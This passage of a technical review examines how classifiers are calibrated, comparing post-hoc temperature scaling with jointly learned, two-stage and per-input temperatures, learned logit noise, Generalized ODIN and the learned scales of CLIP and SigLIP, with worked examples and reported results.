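COG's updates use no calibration data, and Kalampalikis and colleagues present the method as needing none. But they used the held-out images to choose the learning rates, by cross-entropy, and to choose which version of the network to keep from each run, by Brier score.

The stopping point and the learning rate λ_c both affect calibration. The logits grow during training and the network becomes more confident, so choosing when to stop by a proper loss on held-out images also chooses a level of confidence that suits those images. This works like a coarse post-hoc temperature, except that each level of confidence comes with its own set of weights. Tuning λ_c on held-out data has a similar effect, because λ_c sets how fast the calibrator's part of the scale can grow. The uncorrected networks had the same choice of checkpoint, so this does not make the comparison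 unfair, but the experiments provide little evidence about a setting with no held-out data.

Two-stage training depends on held-out data in a similar way. In *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, Jordahn and Olmos (2024) first train a network as usual. They then freeze the layers that produce the features, replace the final layers with randomly initialised ones, and train these on the same training images. Their main network was a Wide ResNet. The table shows ECE with ten bins, followed by NLL.

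| Dataset | Uncorrected | Post-hoc temperature | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9%, 0.49 | 4.4%, 0.30 | 2.2%, 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.7%, 2.26 | 15.2%, 1.37 | 7.1%, 1.13 |
| SVHN | 3.5%, 0.29 | 1.9%, 0.19 | 0.4%, 0.18 |

Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original network's. The layers fitted on training data were better calibrated than a temperature fitted afterwards, which seems at first to contradict Platt. The new layers are not inherently better calibrated, because the same architecture trained in one go had an ECE of 6.7% on CIFAR-10.

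Jordahn and Olmos suggest that with frozen features, the classifier can no longer move images arbitrarily far from the boundary between classes. But the weights in the new layers can still grow, and the frozen features separate the training images about as well as before, so longer training would raise the confidence again. The second stage is too short for this to happen. Jordahn and Olmos stopped it when the validation loss was lowest, after 1.2 epochs on average, so held-out images determined how confident the network became, as with COG.

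They argue that the second stage does more than guard against overfitting, because it lowered the training NLL as well as the test NLL. On CIFAR-100, training NLL fell from 0.116 to 0.089. Post-hoc scaling lowered it further, to 0.074, which is odd for a network that has already minimised its training loss. One possible explanation is that the training figure includes the 5% of images they set aside for validation. If the uncorrected network had its test NLL of 2.26 on those images, they alone would contribute 0.113 of the 0.116.

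The table also shows the best configuration for each dataset. Jordahn and Olmos tried six widths for the new layers, and on CIFAR-10 the ECE of the four widest ranged from 2.2% to 4.0% at nearly the same accuracy. The widest was hardly better than post-hoc scaling. Their post-hoc baseline also looks weak. On CIFAR-100 it left an ECE of 15.2%, while Guo and colleagues reduced a Wide ResNet's from 15.0% to 2.3%.

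Khodaverdian, Banzuzi and Deckenbach (2025) largely reproduced the original results. Kalampalikis and colleagues had less success when they used the method's default settings on their ResNet-101. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 52.7%, and NLL was 1.99, worse than the 1.78 from post-hoc scaling. Two-stage training can work well, but it seems to need tuning for each network.

### Refine first, calibrate afterwards

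Berta and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same overfitting. They would keep the two steps apart and let training ignore calibration altogether.

A proper loss can be split into a calibration error and a refinement error, which measures how well the outputs distinguish the classes. The refinement error is provably the lowest loss that any function of the outputs could achieve, and the calibration error is how much the best such function would reduce the loss. The drop in loss after post-hoc scaling is therefore an estimate of the calibration error. For the ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, this drop suggests that at least 1.20 of the uncorrected NLL of 2.98 was calibration error.

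They work out a simple case exactly. Two classes are equally common, and their inputs follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. A linear classifier then depends on two numbers. Its expertise, a, depends only on the direction of its weights and fixes the error rate, Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its confidence level, s, is the standard deviation of the logit within a class and grows with the length of the weights. The classifier is perfectly calibrated when s = a, so the best temperature is

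T = s / a

An error rate of 10% corresponds to an expertise, a, of 2.56. If training has driven the confidence level, s, up to 7.7, then T is 3, and dividing the logits by T removes the calibration error completely. Training does not force s and a to be equal. On separable data, s keeps growing long after the direction of the weights, which determines a, has nearly settled. This result explains how a single number can correct most of the calibration error, but it relies on the Gaussian shape, and if the classes are unbalanced or off-centre, the correction also needs a constant, like Platt's B.

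Fitting the temperature on held-out data also changes when to stop training. The usual rule, stopping at the lowest validation loss, is a compromise between calibration and refinement. Berta and colleagues instead fit a temperature after every epoch and choose the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling. They trained two networks ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and applied post-hoc scaling under both rules. On CIFAR-100, the new rule lowered the test NLL from 1.015 to 0.983 for one network and from 0.798 to 0.771 for the other. The gains were 2% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on SVHN.

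These gains are small, and the rule does not always favour longer training. In their theoretical model, calibration peaks before refinement when most features are about equally informative, which matches their results on images. Refinement peaks first when a few good features are hidden among many poor ones. On tabular data, the rule clearly helped only with about 10,000 examples or more, with 1,600 of them held out. Results were mixed on smaller datasets.

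By the same reasoning, a fairer test of COG would compare a COG network with an ordinary one after a proper post-hoc fit of both. The loss before correction combines calibration error, which engineers can easily reduce afterwards, with error that post-hoc correction doesn't remove. Berta and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Wang, Feng and Zhang that changes to the training loss can improve calibration before post-hoc correction but not after it. COG-FC would probably benefit from a post-hoc fit too, since its ECE on CIFAR-100 is 8.0%. If it still had the lower NLL after the fit, its training would have produced better features or a better classifier. That would be worth knowing, but it would not be a reason to do without held-out data.

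### What held-out fitting costs

The main argument for joint learning is that it saves held-out data, but fitting a single temperature takes very little. When one T is enough to calibrate a network, fitting it on n held-out examples instead of an unlimited number raises the expected NLL by about 1/(2n), a standard result for any model with one parameter. The increase is about 0.005 for 100 examples and 0.0005 for 1,000. By comparison, using the training-set scale raised the NLL by 0.14 in the two-class example with 1% training error and 10% test error.

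Most engineers already hold out far more data than this to choose learning rates and stopping times, and Guo and colleagues note that the same data can be used for calibration. Berta and colleagues found that, on tables of numbers and categories, fitting T and choosing the epoch on the same held-out examples worked as well as cross-validation. COG saved no data in the experiments of Kalampalikis and colleagues, because both approaches held out the same images.

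A small held-out set may contain no mistakes, in which case β has no finite best value. Berta and colleagues handle this by mixing in the uniform distribution with a weight of 1/(n + 1), which serves much the same purpose as Platt's softened targets. Holding out data also creates a problem if the engineer later wants to train on all of it, because T was fitted to the old weights and a retrained network may need a different value. Platt's cross-validation solves this for SVMs, but few people will want to train a large network four times.

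Kalampalikis and colleagues think holding out data is most burdensome in multi-task learning, where each task may need its own calibrator. For CelebA that means 40 temperatures. However, if every held-out photograph has labels for all 40 attributes, the same photographs can be used to fit all the temperatures. The burden is greater when different tasks have labels for different data, or when labels are so expensive that even a hundred per task is a lot.

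### When the new data are different

Held-out fitting assumes that the held-out data come from the same source as the data the model will later be used on, as Guo and colleagues state. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using rotated images of house numbers and CIFAR images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The table gives the NLL.

| Method | Rotated SVHN | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
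|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 5.29 | 2.03 | 5.70 |
| Post-hoc temperature | 3.05 | 1.19 | 3.32 |
| COG-TS (learned temperature) | 3.35 | 2.36 | 5.23 |
| COG-FC (slow last layer) | 2.43 | 1.57 | 2.88 |

The post-hoc temperature beat the learned one on all three datasets. On corrupted CIFAR-10, COG-TS was worse than no correction. COG-FC did better than post-hoc scaling on two datasets but worse on corrupted CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. In the study by Jordahn and Olmos, two-stage training had a lower ECE than post-hoc scaling on all three kinds of changed data. On corrupted CIFAR-10, for example, its ECE was 11.6%, compared with 16.5% for post-hoc scaling.

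After post-hoc scaling, the ResNet-101 was still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 16% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 31% on corrupted CIFAR-100. A poor fit may explain some of this, but even a perfect fit on clean images would leave a large error. If corruption raised the error rate in the two-class example from 10% to 25% without changing the margin, the best β would fall from 2.20 to 1.10, so the temperature fitted on clean data would be too low by a factor of two. A jointly learned temperature is likely to be even further off, because it reflects the error rate on the training data, which is usually lower still.

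Neither COG-TS nor post-hoc scaling was clearly better on images that belong to none of the classes, either. Kalampalikis and colleagues measured how often an image from a known class gets a higher confidence than one of these unfamiliar images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, this happened 86% of the time with COG-TS and 85% with post-hoc scaling. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, it happened 67% of the time with COG-TS and 73% with post-hoc scaling.

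An engineer who has labelled examples from the new source can refit the temperature on them in seconds without changing the weights. By the estimate above, a few hundred examples are enough. This works just as well for a network that learned its temperature in training, but the refit is then post-hoc scaling, and the new value replaces the learned one.

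## Letting the network set a temperature for each input

A single temperature, however well it fits, scales the logits of every input by the same factor. Suppose a network gives both a sharp photograph and a blurred one the logits 2, 1 and 0. Its confidence is 0.67 for both at T = 1, and the two confidences stay equal at any other global temperature. If T could be 0.5 for the sharp photograph and 2 for the blurred one, the confidences would be 0.87 and 0.51. A per-input temperature can reflect doubt about a particular input, which is closer to what people usually mean by a model's uncertainty.

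### One extra output

The simplest way to build this is to add one output to the last layer. The network calculates the logits from the feature vector h as before. From the same features it also calculates one further number, which an exponential or a similar function makes positive. This number is the scale β(x) = 1/T(x) for the input x, and it multiplies the logits:

pₖ = exp(β(x) zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(β(x) zⱼ)

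With 2,048 features, this adds 2,049 parameters. (A language model can use the same construction to set a temperature for each word fragment.)

Like a global temperature, β(x) cannot change the predicted class, but it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Suppose there are two classes, and the gap between the logits is 3 for one image and 2 for another. The first image has the higher confidence under any global temperature. With T = 3 for the first image and T = 1 for the second, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.88. A good per-input temperature can therefore improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a bad one can make this worse. A lower NLL is proof of better calibration with a global temperature but not with a per-input one, because the separation may have improved instead.

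The extra output β(x) is partly redundant, as a global temperature is. An ordinary network can already sharpen its prediction for a single input by lengthening that input's feature vector, which scales up all its logits (apart from the constants b). β(x) mainly lets the network do this more directly. In a normalised classifier, however, β(x) is identifiable for given cosines.

With two classes, the earlier formula for the best scale now applies to each kind of input separately. If the logit gap is m and the network is right about a fraction r of similar inputs, it gives

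β(x) = ln(r/(1 − r)) / m

If there are two classes and their logits differ by 2, the temperature that makes the network's confidence match r, the fraction of the time it is right, is T = 0.9 when r is 90% and T = 4.9 when r is 60%. Joint training provides few of the mistakes needed to learn r.

### A pedestrian detector that sets its own temperature

Neumann, Zisserman and Vedaldi (2018), in *Relaxed Softmax*, trained such an output jointly with a pedestrian detector. They measured calibration by average calibration error, which gives all M confidence bins the same weight:

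ACE = (1/M) Σₘ |accuracy in bin m − confidence in bin m|

The difference between ACE and ECE matters for detectors because most of the image regions they examine are obviously background. Suppose 990 of 1,000 predictions fall into a bin with a gap of 0.001, and the other ten into a bin with a gap of 0.3. ECE is then 0.4%, while ACE is 15%. ACE shows errors in rarely used bins that barely affect ECE, but it is also noisier, since ten predictions can carry half the weight.

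These are the results on Caltech, a benchmark of street scenes filmed from a car:

| Method | ACE | Uses held-out data for the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 20.6% | no |
| Ordinary softmax, post-hoc scaling | 9.6% | yes |
| Relaxed softmax | 14.7% | no |
| Relaxed softmax, linear correction | 5.6% | yes |

The jointly learned temperature removed less than a third of the error, while post-hoc scaling of the ordinary detector removed more than half. Using both gave the best result. On NightOwls, a set of night-time scenes, ACE fell from 17.7% with the ordinary softmax to as low as 7.6% with the relaxed one.

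Although the probabilities improved, the miss rate, which measures how many pedestrians the detector overlooks, rose from 10.2% to 13.3% on Caltech and from 19.9% to 20.6% on NightOwls. A detector keeps the regions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, so its miss rate depends on how regions from different images rank against each other. The per-input temperature may have worsened this ranking, or joint training may have produced worse features. Ranking the regions by their unscaled logits would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, missing 30% more pedestrians on Caltech is a serious drawback for a safety system, even with better probabilities, and post-hoc scaling with one global temperature avoids it.

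The gradient of the loss does not support Neumann and colleagues' claim that clear samples favour T = 1. Take a clear sample with two classes, where the correct class has a logit of 4 and the other has a logit of 0. The slope of the loss with respect to β = 1/T is −0.072 at β = 1, −0.0013 at β = 2 and −0.00002 at β = 3. The slope is always negative, so training keeps lowering T, but more and more slowly. The temperature would settle at T = 1 only if the programmer capped β at 1 or added a penalty for leaving that value. In practice, a clear sample that starts near T = 1 may well stay there, because its loss is already so small that lowering T further would gain little.

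### Training the module on held-out data

Joy and colleagues, who expected joint training to make a network confident everywhere, train the temperature module afterwards. It works like this:

1. Freeze the classifier and run held-out images through it, keeping their features and logits.
2. Train a variational autoencoder on the features. This is a network that compresses each feature vector into a short code and reconstructs the features from it. The codes of each class have to follow a Gaussian distribution with its own centre and spread.
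3. For each image, calculate how likely its code is under the distribution of every class.
4. Feed this list of likelihoods into a small second network, which outputs T.

The two networks train together in less than a minute for most datasets. The autoencoder is meant to place unusual images far from the centre of any class. When Joy and colleagues plotted the codes for CIFAR-10, the images the classifier got wrong lay far out, while those near the centres contributed little to the calibration error.

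Training pushes T down for correctly classified images and up for misclassified ones, although an early passage in the paper by Joy and colleagues mistakenly reverses the two cases. The module has no information about whether an image was classified correctly, so it gives similar temperatures to images with similar likelihoods, and those temperatures depend on how often such images are misclassified. Held-out data make this possible because they include misclassified images. On CIFAR-100, their classifier misclassified one new image in five.

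The table gives the ECE in per cent for a Wide ResNet trained with cross-entropy. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Test data | Accuracy | Uncorrected | Global T | Per-input T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 2.15 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.7% | 5.76 | 3.76 | 2.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 60.5% | 7.54 | 6.28 | 5.18 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 75.1% | 15.70 | 12.19 | 12.03 |
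| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 18.63 | 12.28 | 12.17 |

The per-input temperature had the lower ECE every time, but the difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs only on CIFAR-100. Part of that difference may come from the baseline, because Berta and colleagues got a lower ECE on the same dataset with a single, carefully fitted temperature. Both corrections can also raise the ECE. Joy and colleagues also trained networks on the Brier score, and for CIFAR-10 these had an ECE of 0.92% uncorrected, 1.88% with a global temperature and 1.65% with a per-input one.

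The learned temperatures track error to some extent. On CIFAR-10, misclassified images tended to get a higher T than correctly classified ones. On CIFAR-10.1, a harder set of similar images, T was higher overall but did not separate right from wrong answers in this way. T seems to reflect which kinds of images are difficult more than which individual images the model gets wrong. For example, animals generally got higher temperatures than vehicles and other objects. When Joy and colleagues blended the average features of cars and birds, T rose in the middle of the blend. For cats and dogs, it was high throughout, which is reasonable because the two classes are easy to confuse.

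There is less evidence that T tracks novelty. On corrupted images, the per-input temperature lowered the ECE by less than 0.2 points compared with the global temperature, leaving it above 12 points. A module that detected unfamiliar images could presumably have raised their temperatures and reduced the ECE much more.

Joy and colleagues also tested whether the new confidences help a model decide which inputs to reject. On CIFAR-100, their score for this (higher is better) was 93.2 with per-input temperatures and 93.0 with a global one. They consider the improvement a significant advantage, but the scores varied by more than four points between runs.

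Roitberg, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?*, used a similar method for a network that recognises drivers' activities, such as talking on the phone, from video. A second network uses the classifier's intermediate features to set a temperature for each video. As in Joy and colleagues' method, it is trained on held-out data with the classifier frozen. It did better than a global temperature, reducing the ECE to about 5% overall and about 2.5% for activities with enough training data. Rare activities remained badly calibrated. This is a general weakness of per-input temperatures, because the network that sets them needs held-out examples of every kind of mistake it is supposed to recognise.

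### Noise instead of a temperature

Another group of methods adds random noise to the logits and learns how much noise each input needs. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) proposed a network that outputs a logit and a noise level σ for each class. The program draws many random versions of the logits with these noise levels, applies the softmax to each, and averages the probabilities. The loss is minus the log of the average probability of the correct class.

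With two classes, the noise acts almost exactly like a temperature. If the gap between the logits is m and the noise gives this gap a variance of s², a standard approximation for the average confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)), with T = √(1 + πs²/8)

For example, a gap of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 without noise. If each logit has noise with σ = 2, then s² is 8, the effective temperature is about 2, and the confidence falls to about 0.88.

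This effective temperature cannot fall below 1. A correct prediction pushes the noise towards zero and therefore T towards 1, which is how Neumann and colleagues expected a learned temperature to behave for clear samples. However, the network can still become overconfident by enlarging the logits. The redundancy also remains, since a small gap between logits with little noise can give the same probability as a large gap with a lot of noise.

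*A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020) explains the noise as part of how annotators choose labels. Suppose annotators add random noise to a score for each class and pick the class with the highest total. If the noise follows the bell-like Gumbel distribution, with the same spread for every class and input, the label probabilities are exactly the ordinary softmax. An ordinary classifier therefore already assumes label noise, but the same amount for every image, whereas learned noise can vary from image to image.

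Picking the highest total is a step function, which gradient descent cannot use, so Collier and colleagues replace it with a softmax at a low or moderate temperature. Lowering this temperature makes the approximation more accurate but the gradients noisier, and they tune it on validation data. It does not measure uncertainty either. The best values were 3 for CIFAR-10 with artificial label noise, 0.15 for a version of ImageNet with 21,843 classes, and 0.05 for PASCAL VOC, a benchmark in which the network classifies every pixel. On that version of ImageNet, learned noise did not improve accuracy at the standard temperature of 1, but at 0.15 it raised accuracy from 45.9% to 46.8%.

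#### What the noise tracks

There is good evidence that learned noise tracks ambiguity. In Kendall and Gal's street scenes, uncertainty was highest along object edges and for objects far from the camera. Human labels are least reliable at edges because annotators mark whole regions instead of single pixels. Collier and colleagues found the same pattern on PASCAL VOC.

Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification*, went further and let the noise of different classes be correlated. They then averaged the learned covariances over 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Of about half a million possible pairs of classes, the five with the largest values were:

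| Classes | Average covariance |
|---|---|
| Partridge and ruffed grouse | −0.46 |
| Projectile and missile | −0.44 |
| Tank suit and maillot (both swimsuits) | −0.42 |
| CRT screen and monitor | −0.37 |
| Tape player and cassette player | −0.34 |

All five are pairs that human annotators could easily mix up, and the network found them without being told which labels were doubtful. The size of the covariance seems to indicate confusion, but the sign is harder to interpret. It was positive (+0.28) for two similar breeds of spaniel, and it does not distinguish obvious types of confusion.

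The noise also helps predict errors. In Kendall and Gal's experiments, precision fell steadily as they included more uncertain pixels. There were exceptions, such as a footpath that the network failed to recognise in one scene. The learned noise did not rise there, but a separate measure of uncertainty about the network's weights did. Kendall and Gal obtained this measure by running the network 50 times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs.

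Kendall and Gal (2017) conclude that learned noise does not increase on unfamiliar data. Their depth-estimation results support this, since a network trained on outdoor scenes had an average noise variance of 0.485 on new outdoor scenes and 0.461 on indoor ones. Their classification results do not support it. For a network trained on street scenes, the uncertainty measure rose from 0.111 on streets to 0.264 indoors, where most of the scene belongs to none of its classes. However, this measure is the entropy of the final probabilities, which depends on the logits as well as the noise, so it may have risen because the logits were closer together. Uncertainty about the network's weights rose almost ninefold, so it was the better sign of unfamiliar data, but the claim that learned noise does not increase is too strong for the classifier.

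Learned noise improves calibration, but post-hoc correction can still help. In 2020, Collier and colleagues deliberately changed between 10% and 60% of the labels in six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their network had an ECE of 4.2% on test data with the same noise, and 2.2% after post-hoc scaling. In the 2021 study, a ResNet-50 with correlated noise had an ECE of 3.3% on ImageNet, compared with 3.9% for an ordinary one. Ensembles of four networks did better, with an ECE of 3.05% for ordinary networks and 1.5% for networks with learned noise.

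The 2021 study also shows that overfitting of the probabilities continues. The table compares ResNet-152 networks trained on ImageNet for 90 and 270 epochs.

| Network | Accuracy, 90 → 270 epochs | Validation NLL, 90 → 270 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% → 76.7% | 0.98 → 1.08 |
| Separate noise for each class | 78.3% → 78.7% | 0.88 → 0.95 |
| Correlated noise | 78.5% → 79.3% | 0.86 → 0.92 |

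Longer training improved the accuracy of all three but also raised their NLL. Learned noise slowed this increase but didn't stop it, as expected if the logits keep growing. The large gain in accuracy is probably the better reason to use the method. When a network can treat a doubtful label as noise, training is less likely to distort its features to fit that label.

### A divisor for unfamiliar inputs

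Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, wanted a learned temperature to detect novelty. Their network calculates each logit as a quotient,

zₖ(x) = hₖ(x) / g(x)

where hₖ(x) is a score for class k, for example a cosine, and g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns jointly with everything else. The divisor g(x) is therefore a per-input temperature that cannot exceed 1.

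The formula imitates the rule that the probability of an image belonging to a class, given that it comes from the familiar data, is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that it comes from the familiar data. For an unfamiliar image, these two probabilities might be only 0.09 and 0.1, but their quotient is 0.9. Hsu and colleagues see this as a reason classifiers are so confident about images unlike anything in their training data. They hoped g(x) would learn to behave like the denominator, close to 1 for familiar images and small for unfamiliar ones.

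An unfamiliar image should get a lower T, which sharpens its probabilities. This reverses the usual meaning of a temperature. The softmax output therefore doesn't indicate whether an image is unfamiliar, so the detector uses the largest hₖ(x) or g(x) instead.

The network isn't trained on unfamiliar images, so it has to learn indirectly to give them a small g(x). Hsu and colleagues argue that when an image lies away from most of the training data, its scores hₖ(x) are low, and lowering g(x) is another way to reduce the loss. The gradient supports this for images the network classifies correctly. With two classes and g(x) = 1/7, an image whose scores differ by 0.3 pushes the scale β(x) = 1/g(x) up about 20 times as hard as one whose scores differ by 0.9. Misclassified images push it down, but a well-fitted training set contains few of them. So joint training tends to give difficult images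 a low temperature, whereas the module of Joy and colleagues gives them a high one because it trains on held-out data.

In the version with cosines, g(x) also cannot be a probability of familiarity. By the earlier formula for normalised classifiers, a confidence of 99% requires a scale of about 6.8 with ten classes and 9.2 with 100, so even a perfectly familiar image would need a g(x) of about 0.15 or 0.11, respectively, to reach that confidence. At best, the order of the values can indicate which images are more familiar.

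That order was informative for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, g(x) failed until Hsu and colleagues added strong dropout, which randomly switches off 70% of the features during training. They suspect that overfitting caused the failure. The scores hₖ(x) were more reliable, especially the cosines. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, a familiar image had a higher cosine score than a picture of a house number 95.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the ordinary softmax confidence. The quotient may not account for the whole improvement, because the 95.9% was achieved with another of their techniques as well, which slightly alters each image before scoring it. The quotient also reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 from 78.5% to about 76%, or from 78.2% to about 77% with dropout.

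A harder test used photographs from 173 classes as familiar data. The table shows the percentage of times a familiar photograph scored higher than an unfamiliar image.

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Generalized ODIN, cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1 | 69.8 |
| Sketches of the familiar classes | 75.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches of new classes | 81.8 | 89.1 |
| Quick drawings of the familiar classes | 78.8 | 96.9 |

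The method recognised new styles of picture much better than new kinds of object. For photographs of new classes, it did worse than the ordinary softmax. Even the more reliable part of the quotient is therefore weak evidence that the right answer is not among the network's classes.

### Temperatures from the logits alone

Recent methods mostly keep the classifier frozen, as Joy and colleagues did, but use a much simpler signal. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, set the temperature from the margin m, the gap between the two highest logits. They prove that the margin narrows down which temperature gives a desired confidence p. For K classes and p above one half, T must lie between

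m / ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)) and m / ln(p/(1 − p))

With ten classes, a margin of 2 between the two highest logits and a desired confidence of 0.8, the temperature must be between 0.56 and 1.44. With two classes, only one temperature gives the desired confidence. The highest logit alone doesn't bound the temperature. The proof doesn't determine what the confidence should be, so a small network has to learn this from held-out data. The paper reports that as few as 50 examples can be enough.

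When Guo, Tao and colleagues trained this small network by minimising NLL, the test NLL fell throughout 80 epochs, but the test ECE started to rise after epoch 30. By the end, NLL was 15% lower than at epoch 30 and ECE was 8% higher, so they train on a smooth version of ECE instead. This result does not contradict the case for fitting a global temperature by NLL. With more than two classes, a temperature that depends on the margin can change how inputs rank by confidence, so NLL can fall because the confidences separate right from wrong answers better, even while calibration gets slightly worse.

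Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, need only two fitted numbers, a and b:

T(x) = a(1 − q(x)) + b

Here q(x) is the share of held-out predictions that are no more confident than the new one. If a and b are both 1, the least confident predictions get T = 2, the median gets 1.5 and the most confident get 1. Both a and b must be positive, so lower confidence always gives a higher temperature. This suits ordinary datasets, where Chakraborty and colleagues found the largest errors among the least confident predictions. When a few classes had most of the training images, the largest errors were in the middle of the confidence range, which T cannot single out because it is linear in q.

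They report better calibration than earlier post-hoc methods, including on corrupted data, and attribute this robustness to using ranks instead of confidences. However, q(x) ranks a new prediction against the old held-out ones, so it falls if corruption lowers all the confidences. This may help, because a lower q(x) raises T, which is the right correction if the network has become overconfident.

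*Conformal prediction* can be used to set T(x) without training a module. A conformal method outputs a set of classes instead of one, and uses held-out data to make the set contain the correct class at a chosen rate, for example 90% of the time. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) searches for the temperature at which the classes in the set have a total probability of 90%. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, this temperature is 1.07 if the set contains the top two classes and 0.44 if it contains only the first. However, the 90% rate is an average over all inputs. The correct class may be in the set much less often for difficult images, and the method would still assign the set a probability of 90%.

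The margin and the confidence rank are both functions of the logits. Methods based on them can correct errors that vary with confidence, but like a global temperature, they cannot distinguish an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one with the same logits. The ensemble method of Heiss and colleagues sometimes can, because its networks' predictions may agree on the ambiguous image and differ on the unfamiliar one. It needs only its two global constants, not a per-input temperature, and they fit those constants by minimising NLL on the validation data.

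## Learned scales in released image-text and language models

Most of the networks discussed so far are research models with a fixed list of classes. CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 image-text model, has a jointly learned temperature but no fixed classes, and people use it and its successors for many tasks. These models are normalised classifiers, so β is identifiable, but the training task that determined β is quite unlike the tasks people later use the models for.

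### Captions as classes

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector of length 1, and the other does the same for a text. OpenAI trained both on 400 million captioned images from the internet, in batches of 32,768, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. Each training step goes like this:

1. Calculate the cosine between every image and every caption in the batch, and multiply all the cosines by β.
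2. For each image, apply a softmax across all the captions and take the loss for the image's own caption.
3. For each caption, apply a softmax across all the images and take the loss for the caption's own image.
4. Average the losses, and update both networks and β.

In this method, called contrastive training, the "classes" for an image are the 32,768 captions in its batch, which change with every batch. To sort photographs into ten categories, a user writes one short text per category, such as "a photo of a dog", and applies the softmax across those ten texts. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model has seen no labelled examples of the task.

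OpenAI started CLIP's T at 0.07 (β = 14.3) and capped β at 100 to prevent unstable training. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that T then converged to 0.01, and *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) reports a final T of exactly 0.01 for every CLIP model it examined. This corresponds to β = 100, so these models finished training at the cap. OpenAI did not choose the cap with calibration in mind, and the learned temperature doesn't show where β would have stopped without it.

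SigLIP, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for every pair. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, calculate the probability that an image and a caption belong together as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · cosine − b))

Both β and the shift b are trainable, starting at 10 and −10. The starting value of b reflects how rare matches are. In a batch of 32,768, each image has one matching caption and 32,767 others, so the log-odds that a random caption is the right one are −10.4. In a short training run, these starting values gave 63.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Starting b at 0 lowered accuracy to 61.7%, and starting β at 1 as well lowered it to 53.7%. When Zhai and colleagues left out some of the mismatched pairs, b ended up higher. The learned b therefore depends on the make-up of the batches, which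 the engineer chooses.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, report learned values of β = 117.8 and b = −12.9 for one released model. For what appears to be the same model, they measured an average cosine of 0.097 between ImageNet photographs and their correct labels, and −0.032 between photographs and wrong labels. The formula gives a correct pair with the average cosine a probability of only 18%.

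Users who classify images with SigLIP usually apply a softmax across the labels instead, as *BiCLIP* (2026) explains. The shift b then cancels, because it adds the same number to every logit. With ten labels and the same average cosines, the softmax gives the correct label a probability above 99.999%. Confidence is lower on real photographs, because some wrong labels have much higher cosines. The sigmoid gives the probability that a text belongs to the image at all, while the softmax assumes that one of the ten texts fits and gives the probability that it is this one. Both use the same learned β, but training fitted it only for the sigmoid.

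### From thousands of captions to ten labels

CLIP uses a softmax in both training and classification, but its β may still not suit a task with ten labels, seemingly because the number of classes differs. By the class-count formula, 99% confidence requires a β of about 15 with 32,768 captions but only 6.8 with ten labels. A β learned on large batches might therefore make the model overconfident on tasks with few labels.

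The number of classes is not a sufficient reason, though, because a model choosing among 32,768 captions is also wrong more often and should be less confident. Suppose the logits were exact, with each equal to the logarithm of how much more common a caption is with this image than in general, up to a constant for the image. The same β would then be right for any shorter list of equally common labels that includes the correct one. For example, if three such labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and we learn that the third is impossible, the other two should rise to 0.67 and 0.33. The softmax gives these values when we remove the third logit and leave β unchanged.

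Real logits have errors, which can differ between captions and labels. The wrong captions in a batch are random, so most describe something unrelated to the image. The loss therefore depends largely on how well the network can distinguish unrelated subjects, such as a dog and a bridge, whereas a user's ten labels may all be breeds of dog. Captions also often contain details that single out one photograph, such as a place or an event, while "a photo of a dog" fits millions of photographs. Because of the cap, a β of 100 may not be the best value even for captions.

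The number of alternatives affects how well a given temperature works in training. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) considers a right answer with a cosine of C and wrong answers that all have a cosine of −C. At T = 0.25, when C has reached its best value of 1, the gradient is still 0.003 with one wrong answer and about 15 times larger, 0.04, with 15 wrong answers. The paper concludes that no temperature works for every task, which is a reason to learn T but also not to expect a learned T to transfer.

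### How well calibrated CLIP is

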